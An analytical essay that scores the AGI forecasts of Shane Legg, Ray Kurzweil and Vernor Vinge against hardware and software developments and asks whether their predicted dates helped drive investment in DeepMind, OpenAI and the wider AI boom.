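In 2009 Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020, and his graph put the first such machine in 2019. He was about two years too early, a small error for a ten-year forecast. The usual record of these speeds is the TOP500, a twice-yearly list that ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of equations. According to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022), Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to pass 10¹⁸, in May 2022. Japan's Fugaku had led the list for the previous two years. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives Fugaku's speed as 4.42 × 10¹⁷, a little under half of Legg's figure.

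His next figure, 10²⁰ before 2030, looks much worse. China's LineShine led in November 2026 with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The top speed would have to double about every seven months to reach 10²⁰ by the end of 2029, but the last doubling took four years.

However, the list has become a poor guide to the computing power available for AI. Its main test requires high-precision arithmetic, which neural networks do not need. On a test that allows lower precision, Frontier had reached 6.86 × 10¹⁸ operations per second by June 2022, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). Much of the new hardware also goes into AI data centres instead of traditional supercomputers. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives this as the reason for the record low number of new machines on the latest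 list.

*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (Weng, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same list, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI hardware is equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 100,000 of them reach 10²⁰ on paper, and the largest AI data centres have more than that. Legg's 10²⁰ therefore arrived early in low-precision operations, the measure that matters for AI, although it will probably be late on the measure he used.

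### A substitute for the cortex

Legg's prediction about algorithms is harder to judge. He expected "hierarchical temporal generative models" to serve as substitutes for the cortex by about 2019. Such models learn in layers, handle sequences over time, and can generate new examples of what they have learned.

A large language model fits that description fairly well. It has many layers, and it learns by predicting the next piece of a text from what came before. But none of the candidate methods Legg listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, became the basis of these models. They use the *transformer*, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Legg did end his list with "etc.", so he was predicting a type of model rather than a specific design, and he was roughly right about the type and the timing.

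Whether these models can do the cortex's job is still a matter of judgement. In 2023 Legg compared a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, to the connections in the cortex, because both absorb general patterns slowly. He compared the text a model can process at once to working memory. He told Patel that the missing part was something like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. He thought adding this would take a new design, not just a larger model.

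In 2009, however, he had called the cortex the really tough part. He later said that researchers found a good substitute for it more or less on schedule, but that a different part of the brain's design then delayed them. In December 2025, he still listed the ability to keep learning new skills among the main gaps.

Legg had also expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to underlie the whole design. For several years that looked right, since DeepMind's best-known successes, including AlphaGo, relied on it. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, then overtook those systems. Reinforcement learning has since become important again, but as a later stage of training. Developers first used it to make language models more helpful, and later to teach them to reason through problems.

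Legg's 2008 thesis anticipated this order better than his blog did. It discussed *AIXI*, a theoretical agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with an ideal method of predicting any sequence, then adds a search for the actions that will bring the most reward. Legg told Patel that a very good predictor was therefore most of the way to being a general agent, and that recent progress closely matched this idea. The thesis also suggested measuring intelligence by asking a machine to fill in missing words in a text, which resembles how developers train language models.

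This is probably the best evidence that any of the three men understood how AGI would be reached. But no computer can run AIXI, and the theory didn't show how good a practical approximation would be or when one would appear. The evidence can therefore support Legg's ideas about how to build an AGI, but not his date of 2028.

### Was Gato the proto-AGI?

Legg expected a proto-AGI by the end of 2019. It had to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. Readers who later revisited the prediction suggested DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, as a match. One of them guessed that researchers could have built something similar by 2019 if anyone had tried hard.

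Gato is a good match for Legg's milestone, but it arrived about three years late and did not process sound. Patel pointed out to Legg in 2023 that Gato had not caught on as ChatGPT had, and Legg answered that it was early days for systems that combine many kinds of input. The most influential models of those years worked mainly with text, and developers added images and sound later.

He named another milestone in 2011, when asked in a questionnaire what achievement would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He said we would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and transfer what it learned from one to another. Gato played many games, but there was little sign that learning one helped it much with the next. If Gato still counts as the milestone, the five years end in 2027.

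### Kurzweil's price curve

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil extended his price-performance graph to 2008 and described the growth as perfectly smooth and doubly exponential through 110 years of wars, depressions and recoveries.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much less accurate over the next decade. He had predicted that in 2019 a device costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 in 2019 money, would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. An Apple iMac Pro with the best processor cost more than $10,000 and performed about 1.1 × 10¹³, roughly 1,800 times less, which is a gap of about 11 doublings. Even with the hundredfold saving he expected from neural-network calculations, the gap is 18-fold, or about four years at his rate of one doubling a year.

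Kurzweil's figure for 2029 is even further from being met. He expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of a thousand brains. By his estimate, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which would take about 20,000 H100s. Legg was right to doubt in 2009 that double exponential growth would last much longer.

AI software did not develop as Kurzweil expected. In his chapter on 2019, scientists have made significant progress in scanning the brain and working out its algorithms, and engineers have used the results to design neural networks. Evolutionary programs wire those networks, and many computers are built from three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes. But engineers still build computers from silicon, and they train networks by making many small corrections to their weights. The networks learned from text, images and other data that people had produced, without anyone having to decode the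 brain's regions first.

Kurzweil was right about the general importance of neural networks, an idea many researchers in 1999 would have dismissed. He expected most computation in 2019 to go to massively parallel neural networks and evolutionary algorithms. "Most" was too strong for 2019, and evolutionary algorithms never became that important, but neural networks did become the dominant approach to AI. Brain science only loosely inspired these networks, though he had thought engineers would need it as a blueprint.

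### How often was Kurzweil right?

Kurzweil is the only one of the three who made enough dated predictions to score. They are hard to score, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argued, and the results depend heavily on who scores them.

Kurzweil's score of his own predictions is the best known. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and judged 115 of them (78%) entirely correct. He called another 12 (8%) "essentially correct", because they were only a few years from coming true and he had made his predictions by decade, which brought the total to 127 (86%). He rated 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

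Kurzweil interpreted his predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true partly because people clipped iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. These readings are not absurd, since a reader in 1999 might well have called a smartphone a computer, but someone who expected computerised clothing would not have thought the prediction had come true.

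The 86% figure has also been overstated. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes Kurzweil as saying that 86% of his predictions were "correct to the year", but by his own count only 78% were. If a prediction for 2009 still counts when it comes true a few years late, the same allowance would extend his 2029 date into the early 2030s.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group rated them through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement.

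| Assessors | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The volunteers had their own biases. Some may not have known about products that already existed, and someone who sees a vague prediction fail is likely to judge it more harshly than the person who made it. The score also depends on how the assessors split the text into predictions. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, so Kurzweil lost a point for the intelligent roads and gained one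 for the conventional local roads.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself, which seems fair. Kurzweil's predictions were not answers to yes-or-no questions, so being right 30% of the time is much better than chance, though nobody has a good way to measure how much better. Other people's predictions from 1999 would be the natural comparison.

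Kurzweil's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. About half of the ratings of his predictions for 2019 were plain "false". The volunteers unanimously rated five statements false, all of them about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch. They gave the highest marks to predictions that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption.

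Some readers of these results suggested Kurzweil was usually right but ten years early. Others thought everything took about twice as long as he expected. Human-level AI would arrive in 2039 if his 2029 prediction followed the first pattern, and in 2059 if it followed the second. If AGI does arrive around 2029, this forecast will have been much more accurate than most of the others in the same book, so his overall record is a poor reason to trust the date.

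His predictions about software have held up better than those about hardware and biology. One reader of the 2019 list noticed that speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all become good enough only in the previous few years. The methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect that progress. The software predictions are the most relevant to AGI, but picking them out after seeing the results makes them look somewhat better than they should.

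### Vinge's routes and symptoms

Of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described, computers that become intelligent on their own have come closest by far. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Yet no brain implant or biological treatment has made anyone superhumanly intelligent. He also had in mind a more modest kind of amplification, a person working with a good computer. That has become far more powerful, but mainly because of progress in AI.

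Vinge was right that the internet would be important to AI, but largely for a different reason than the one he gave. In 1993, when few people outside universities used the internet, he thought it was advancing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else." He imagined people and machines becoming parts of one larger mind. The internet instead became essential as a huge store of text from which language models could learn.

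Vinge also listed symptoms of an approaching singularity, including the automation of higher and higher level jobs, which would end in true technological unemployment. AI now does skilled work in programming and mathematics, so the automation is happening, but it has not led to mass unemployment so far. Todd counts this among the few things that most forecasters got right.

Another symptom Vinge predicted was that radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the delay had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, but his own idea of the singularity took far longer. AGI researchers were still hiding their interest from colleagues in 2009, sixteen years after his essay. The singularity did eventually become a familiar notion, as he expected.

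Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". That event has not happened. Progress so far has come in many public steps, each with a new model that people could try, which makes a complete surprise less likely than it seemed in 1993.

Vinge had named a leveling-off of hardware in the early 2000s as a sign that the singularity would not happen, but supercomputers kept improving rapidly through that decade and the next. Growth in the TOP500 has slowed since, but engineers can evidently still design and build enormous machines, and are building them for AI. Vinge's view that intelligent machines would need hardware well beyond the brain's power also fits events. In 2022, Frontier was about 55 times as fast as Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed and 11,000 times as fast as Moravec's, yet no AGI existed.

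### Was computing power the driver?

Gwern Branwen, a former sceptic who writes about AI under a pseudonym, makes the best case for the three men. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalls reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding their argument close to magical thinking. Branwen could not see why a computer as powerful as a brain should make the right algorithm appear, because good algorithms seemed to need deep insight.

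Neural networks began to win at image recognition in the early 2010s. Over the following years, Branwen watched them do more and more as the networks, the data sets and the number of chips all grew. The crucial test came in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had built with much the same design as GPT-2 but made more than a hundred times larger. If size did not matter much, GPT-3 should have been unimpressive. It was so much better than GPT-2 that Branwen decided Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil had been right.

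This was a real test of their forecasts, because many experts expected the opposite. The AGI specialists surveyed in 2009 thought that even an enormous budget would make little difference. Kurzweil and Legg were much closer to the truth on this point.

Branwen recalls Legg forecasting a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. The 2019 system is in Legg's posts, but the separate stage for agents is not. Legg also wrote in 2009 that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. He may have been right in a narrow sense. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which the supercomputer he expected for 2011 could have performed in about six months, running continuously. But nobody would have given the world's fastest computer to such a project for half a year without having seen smaller versions succeed. Researchers needed computing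 to become cheap enough for thousands of failed experiments, so the growth in computing power after 2009 mattered a great deal.

Better methods mattered as well. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the image-recognition network that won in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. On his account, researchers first had to find a method worth scaling up. This is compatible with the view of Legg and Kurzweil, who both expected computing power to help people find such methods, but it leaves open how long the search would take. None of the three forecasters published a prediction that a program trained to continue text would learn to write code, answer questions and prove theorems.

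They also left out how much money people would spend. The computing power that companies buy in a year equals their spending multiplied by the computing power that each dollar buys, so the yearly growth factors multiply too:

growth in computing = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

Weng cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI computing power added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 1.41-fold a year, so spending must be growing 1.77-fold. Larger budgets would then account for more than 60% of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if computing per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil expected, spending would have to grow 25% a year.

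Kurzweil did include rising expenditure in his equations, but as the world's total spending on computing, which helped improve chips. His date depended on how much computing one person could buy for $1,000. Moravec had ruled out large budgets because imitating one person would not justify the cost. He missed that a company can train a model once and then run copies of it for millions of customers, which makes a very expensive machine worth buying.

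Kurzweil therefore made two large errors that partly cancelled. Computing became cheaper more slowly than he predicted, and companies spent vastly more on it than his argument required. Matching the machine he had predicted for $4,000 would have taken about 1,800 of those iMacs, which would have cost more than $18 million. By the 2020s, AI companies were spending far more than that to train a single model. If they had kept to small budgets, his date would probably look much too early by now.

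Legg came a little closer to foreseeing the spending. In the 2011 questionnaire, he warned that large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race once mainstream researchers took the risks of AGI seriously. But he did not say a race would make AGI arrive sooner.

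## Did the dates help to bring about what they predicted?

AI companies in the 2020s spent far more on computing than Vinge, Kurzweil or Legg had allowed for, and their forecasts may be part of the reason. On this account, people who read that AGI would arrive around 2030 founded companies to build it and persuaded investors to fund them. The companies spent the money on computers and researchers, and progress came sooner than it otherwise would have.

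To support that account, the evidence has to show that someone acted because of a date, not just that a founder or investor shared a forecaster's beliefs. Someone can learn from Kurzweil that computing will keep getting cheaper and start an AI company for that reason, while paying no attention to the year 2029.

### How an expectation can fulfil itself

The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about *self-fulfilling prophecies* in a 1948 essay. The You On AI Field Guide's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* summarises the idea as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it come true. A date for AGI would fit this description if AGI arrived on that date only because someone had published the prediction.

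The best-studied example in technology is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how this observation became an industry plan. The American chip makers' association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments planned research around it. Moore said in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that progressed more slowly than the law predicted would fall behind.

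A shared schedule helped because no company can make a better chip alone. A firm that builds machines for printing finer circuits needs other firms to have the right materials and designs ready at about the same time. Moore's law also set targets that companies could check their progress against every year or two, so they soon knew if they were late.

A date for AGI offers no such targets. In 2015 nobody could measure progress towards AGI, so no company could tell whether it was behind schedule for 2029. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the *scaling laws* that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. With these, a company could estimate the improvement from a larger model before paying to train it.

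Wanting a trend to continue doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Chip makers had strong reasons to keep improving at the old rate in the 2010s, yet the price of computing fell much more slowly than Kurzweil had predicted. Still, the three men's hardware forecasts were safer than simple extrapolations because an industry was working to continue the trend, but nobody had a comparable plan for the software.

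Sociologists study such effects in a field called the *sociology of expectations*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which applies this research to essays by people at the forefront of AGI development, traces it to work by van Lente in 1993 and by Borup and colleagues in 2006. Their central idea is that promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. *The Compulsory Imaginary* adds that the AGI essays combine a grand vision of the future with specific technical claims, partly to make the vision believable. Naming a year could also make the vision more believable, since "AGI by 2029" sounds more like a finding than "AGI one day".

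### From Legg's blog to DeepMind

DeepMind is the strongest case for the influence of a date, because Legg, one of the three forecasters, helped to found it. He published his probability distribution in December 2009 and then started the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, officially on 15 November 2010.

Hassabis connects DeepMind with Legg's forecasts. In Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, a transcript of his interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, he recalls that Legg used to write blog posts about when AGI would arrive. He says that "we" extrapolated progress in computing and algorithms and predicted that AGI would arrive about twenty years after the company's start. That means 2030, two years after Legg's mean and five after his most likely year. Hassabis thinks they are "pretty much on track", and he told Axios in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030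 (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)).

This is good evidence that the founders had a timetable, though it comes from Hassabis's memory many years later. It is much weaker evidence that the timetable led them to start the company. Hassabis wanted to work on AI long before he met Legg. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson quotes Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis the board game go at Cambridge, as saying that Hassabis already had a plan at 20 for what he needed to do before going into AI. In the summer of 1997, two years before Kurzweil published his 2029 date, Hassabis told a Japanese games master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human go player. He said on a DeepMind podcast that he had long had a company like DeepMind in mind and had been "working back" from it.

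Legg's own path shows more influence from a forecaster, but he says he took the argument about exponential growth, not the year, from Kurzweil's 1999 book.

A timetable may have mattered more for the kind of company they built. Founders who expect AGI in twenty years have a reason to spend the first ten on research, whereas a fifty-year wait would require them to find something to sell. DeepMind had no obvious product. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby agreed that Peter Thiel's partners eventually stopped investing because they wanted to know where the product was.

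### What persuaded Peter Thiel?

Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, was DeepMind's first major investor. He also funded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Kurzweil helped start in 2006. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, mainly so that he could have a minute with Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 about using neuroscience to build AGI, with DeepMind's logo on his opening slide.

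*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he opened with a remark about the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel was interested and invited Hassabis and his co-founders back the next day. Thiel and his firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel had decided within the first meeting (Business Insider, *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding*, 2023). It was harder to convince him that a technology company could succeed in London.

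The idea of the singularity helped DeepMind raise money. Without the conference, Hassabis would have needed another way to reach Thiel, and Mallaby thinks nobody else would have invested. But the accounts of the pitch mention chess and no predicted date for AGI.

Thiel's own views on timing suggest that the dates were not his reason for funding work on AGI. At the 2009 summit he said that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. That worry seems to have given him a good reason to pay for the work, whereas he would have had little reason to if he had been sure that AGI would arrive by 2028 whatever he did.

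An investor also doesn't need to believe a forecast to bet on it. Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought the company, so they got back about 51 times what they had put in. If they had known the size of the payoff in advance, a 2% chance (1/51) would have been enough to break even. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) describes the investment as an improbable bet, made when most people considered AI a dead end. The investors collected their money after less than four years, though no AGI had been built.

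### Google buys the company

The later steps, from money to computers to progress, are well documented for DeepMind. Google bought it in January 2014 for about $650 million, and Mallaby says Google later spent nearly a billion dollars a year on its research in London. Hassabis had turned down an offer from Elon Musk partly because Musk did not have enough computers. Two years after the sale, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best go players, a feat most researchers had expected to take another decade. Google's money and computers very likely helped, though those researchers may simply have been too pessimistic.

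The sources give several reasons for Google's purchase of DeepMind, and none is a predicted date for AGI. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wanted the company after he saw its program learn to play Atari video games. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. His interest in AI may well be older than Kurzweil's 1999 book.

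Hassabis decided to sell DeepMind after an auction in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had built an unusually accurate image-recognition network with two students, and the three offered themselves to the highest bidder. Google won with a bid of $44 million. DeepMind had dropped out early, and Hassabis concluded that it could not compete for researchers against companies with so much money.

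DeepMind's sale also helped to create its main rival. Musk had invested in the company to be closer to AI, after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars. Musk lost his influence when Google took over, and he quarrelled with Page about whether AI would destroy humanity. He co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in late 2015. Some of OpenAI's researchers left to start Anthropic in 2021.

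Legg predicted in early 2010 that more groups would start AGI projects, especially from 2015. OpenAI, founded in 2015, fits that prediction closely, and Legg's company, DeepMind, was one of the reasons it was founded. Legg therefore helped to cause something he had forecast, but he did so by building a company. There is no sign that Musk or Altman had read the forecast.

Tracing the whole AI boom back to Legg's blog becomes more uncertain with each step. Suppose there is a 20% chance that DeepMind would not have existed without his date, a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and a 50% chance that the boom would have come much later without OpenAI. The chance that the boom's timing depended on the date is then only 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). These numbers are only illustrative, and 20% seems high given how early Hassabis made his plans.

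### Kurzweil at Google, Musk's 2029 and Son's singularity

Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012. The Greek newspaper To Vima presents him as a man who then "set out to build" the future he had predicted. His date certainly didn't prevent the hire, but Google had other reasons to want an inventor with his record. It was also buying AI talent widely, and in the same year it bid for Hinton's group and began pursuing DeepMind. Google's most important technical contribution to later language models was the transformer, which Kurzweil did not help invent.

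On 30 May 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would arrive by 2029, the same year Kurzweil had given. Gary Marcus responded by offering Musk a $100,000 bet. Musk may have remembered the year from Kurzweil or arrived at it himself. The *Timeline of AI timelines* records no reference to Kurzweil in Musk's prediction, and by 2022 many people were giving dates around 2030.

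Musk gave the 2029 date too late for it to explain his most important decisions. He had invested in DeepMind about ten years earlier and had helped to found OpenAI in 2015. Metz and colleagues describe his motives as fear of superintelligent machines and anger at losing DeepMind. He also did not keep to 2029. In November 2023 he said that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within three years, which meant by late 2026.

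Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has a longer history with the idea. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive, who recalls Son talking to him obsessively about AI and the singularity ten years before ChatGPT but mentions no predicted year. Son probably got the word "singularity" from Kurzweil, directly or through others, because Kurzweil's 2005 book had done so much to spread it. But Sama also describes Son putting his faith in companion robots with "emotional intelligence", which sounds less like Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with AI.

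SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI in April 2025. Son had apparently believed in the singularity for more than a decade by then, so belief alone cannot explain why he invested in 2025 and not in 2015. By 2025 OpenAI had a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

### Investors who had seen results

Much the same is true of the other large investments in AI. Investors put in more as researchers had more to show them.

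| Year | Investment | Amount | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiel and his firm in DeepMind | $2.25 million | A pitch, with no product |
| 2012 | Google for Hinton and two students | $44 million | Their image-recognition network |
| 2014 | Google for DeepMind | About $650 million | A program that learned Atari games |
| 2019 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $1 billion | Musk had left, and OpenAI needed money |
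| 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $10 billion | ChatGPT's launch |
| 2025 | SoftBank and others in OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | Two more years of ChatGPT |

Beliefs about the singularity most clearly played a role in Thiel's investment, which was about 18,000 times smaller than SoftBank's in 2025. A small investment can still matter a great deal if it keeps a young company in business. But later, much larger investments paid for the computing power behind the models of the 2020s.

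Hinton's result also depended on cheap hardware that nobody had made for AGI. His students trained their network on two graphics chips sold for playing video games. Gamers had paid for years of improvement in those chips, and the same arithmetic that draws a scene on a screen could train a neural network. If Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg had never published a date, people would still have bought the chips and Hinton would still have been working on neural networks.

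ChatGPT then showed that ordinary people wanted the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that it reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Microsoft made its $10 billion investment at about that time. Google, whose shares were down 11% three months after the launch, hurried to release its own chatbot. A company in that position has to spend money on AI whether its managers expect AGI in 2029, in 2060 or never.

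Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, is a useful test because he knew Kurzweil's forecast and rejected it. The *Timeline of AI timelines* quotes him as saying in 2016 that human-level AI would take "at least 5 times as long" as Kurzweil said. Kurzweil's date was then 13 years away, so Gates expected it in 2081 or later. In 2022 he told Altman that he doubted large language models could work and would stay sceptical until one passed an advanced biology exam, a demonstration that no forecast could provide. Five months later OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right.

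Earlier forecasts are another reason to doubt that the dates helped. Simon, Good and Minsky were more eminent in their time than Legg was in 2009, and some of them expected human-level AI sooner than he did. Metz and colleagues write that few people were interested in AI by 2010, after half a century of disappointment. If confident dates were enough to produce AGI, it would have arrived in the 1980s. The later dates could still have had an effect, because a date may help only when the technology is nearly ready, and no amount of investment could have produced AGI on the computers of the 1960s.

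Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 is a weak point in the argument from results. ChatGPT was three years away, and OpenAI had little to sell. OpenAI's declared purpose was to build AGI, and someone who thought AGI impossible would probably not have invested so much. A general belief that AGI might come within a few decades seems to have influenced the investment, and Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg had all helped to spread that belief. But there is no evidence that the particular years they predicted played any part.

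### Do vague dates attract more money than fixed ones?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies research on expectations to AGI, and his conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed dates raised the money. He defines *deep hype* as promises of a transformed civilisation set too far in an indefinite future for anyone to check. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but deep hype can last much longer because AGI always seems close enough to justify investing now and far enough away to explain why it hasn't arrived.

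Belsunces Gonçalves includes both Legg's 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and more flexible forecasts among the predictions that keep AGI's arrival uncertain. Altman, for example, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to five, that would be between 2030 and 2038. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, and that this vagueness lets promoters avoid accountability.

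If he is right, a fixed date is a poor way to raise money, because it eventually arrives. Kurzweil's date has stayed at 2029 instead of moving later, so a company that had promised its investors AGI by then would now have about three years left to deliver it.

His paper analyses public statements, not investors' decisions, so it can show that promises and money appeared together but not that one led to the other. It also wrongly places an open letter of March 2023 after a Senate hearing in May. One of his own examples suggests that investors wanted something more concrete than a vision. According to reports he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI for their agreement as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

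The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which focuses more on public debate than on investment, argues that the promise of AGI "just over the horizon" makes the industry's present course look inevitable and harder to oppose. The dates seem more likely to have had this effect than to have led to the founding of any particular company. Someone who believes that AGI will arrive in 2029 whatever anyone does may see little point in trying to prevent it.

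### Would it spoil the forecasters' record?

Legg is helping to build AGI, so if it arrives in 2028, his prediction could have been right because he knew the field well or because he worked faster to meet the date. Kurzweil has been partly in the same position since 2012. Vinge never worked on AGI and was the nearest of the three to a pure observer.

How much this matters depends on how strongly a forecast can move the event. Let N be the year in which AGI would have arrived without the forecast, d the predicted year, and s the share of the gap between them that the forecast closes. The actual arrival year, A, is then:

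A = N − s(N − d)

and the forecaster's remaining error is:

A − d = (1 − s)(N − d)

Suppose that AGI would have arrived in 2045 without Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, and that the forecast closed a quarter of the gap. AGI would then arrive in 2041, and he would still be wrong by 12 years. If a forecast closes a share s of the gap, it comes within three years of the actual date only if it would have been within 3/(1 − s) years without that effect, which is four years when s is a quarter.

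This can be combined with the earlier example, in which someone who understands a technology has a 40% chance of predicting its arrival to within three years and someone who is guessing has a 10% chance. The first person's errors are assumed to follow a bell curve, and the guesser's to be spread evenly over thirty years on either side of the true date. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of understanding over guessing when the predicted date is right to within three years.

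| Share of the gap closed | Original error that still looks accurate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 4.0 |
| 25% | 4 years | 3.9 |
| 50% | 6 years | 3.5 |
| 75% | 12 years | 2.4 |
| 90% | 30 years | 1.0 |

If a forecast moved an event halfway from when it would otherwise have happened to the predicted date, the forecaster would deserve only a little less credit. The evidence suggests a far smaller effect for all of these dates. The loss of credit becomes serious only when people can move the event almost at will, as chip makers nearly could for a while with the next generation of chips.

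The formula assumes that a forecast pulls AGI towards the predicted year. General excitement would instead bring AGI forward by about the same amount whatever year anyone had named. If excitement brought it forward from 2035 to 2029, Kurzweil's date would look perfect and a forecast of 2035 would look six years too late. Kurzweil would still have been right, since the excitement was part of the world he was predicting. But his arithmetic about computing power would deserve less of the credit, especially as he gave no estimate of how much his own readers would speed up AGI's arrival.

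### Planning for a date that nobody names

By 2026 the founders of DeepMind were planning for AGI's arrival. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Hassabis announced in August that he would hand over day-to-day control of the lab. He had earlier declared that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays and debate about AGI. Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika are its directors, and Legg is also managing editor.

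The institute's launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, a higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI. According to Constantin, the essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that those gaps are expected "to be closed soon". The essay lists cyberattacks, biological risks and the possible loss of control over self-improving systems as dangers to prepare for. The preparations would be much the same whether "soon" meant 2028 or 2032.

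Planning of this kind doesn't require much confidence in a date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends treating AGI in the same way. The institute shows that its directors take an early arrival seriously, since people who expected AGI in 2060 would have little reason to publish essays about it now. It may also add to the expectations it responds to, because competitors have another reason to hurry when a company with Google's resources says that AGI is close. The institute does, however, describe its essays as the views of their authors and not of Google.

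A forecast can also make itself wrong, because people who believe that AGI is close and dangerous may slow its development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the release of its most advanced models without pausing altogether. Legg told the Financial Times that the proposal was "worth considering", and said that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of the means of controlling it. Slower releases would not necessarily delay AGI, because a company could build it months before letting anyone outside use it.

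## How close are the dates to coming true in December 2026?

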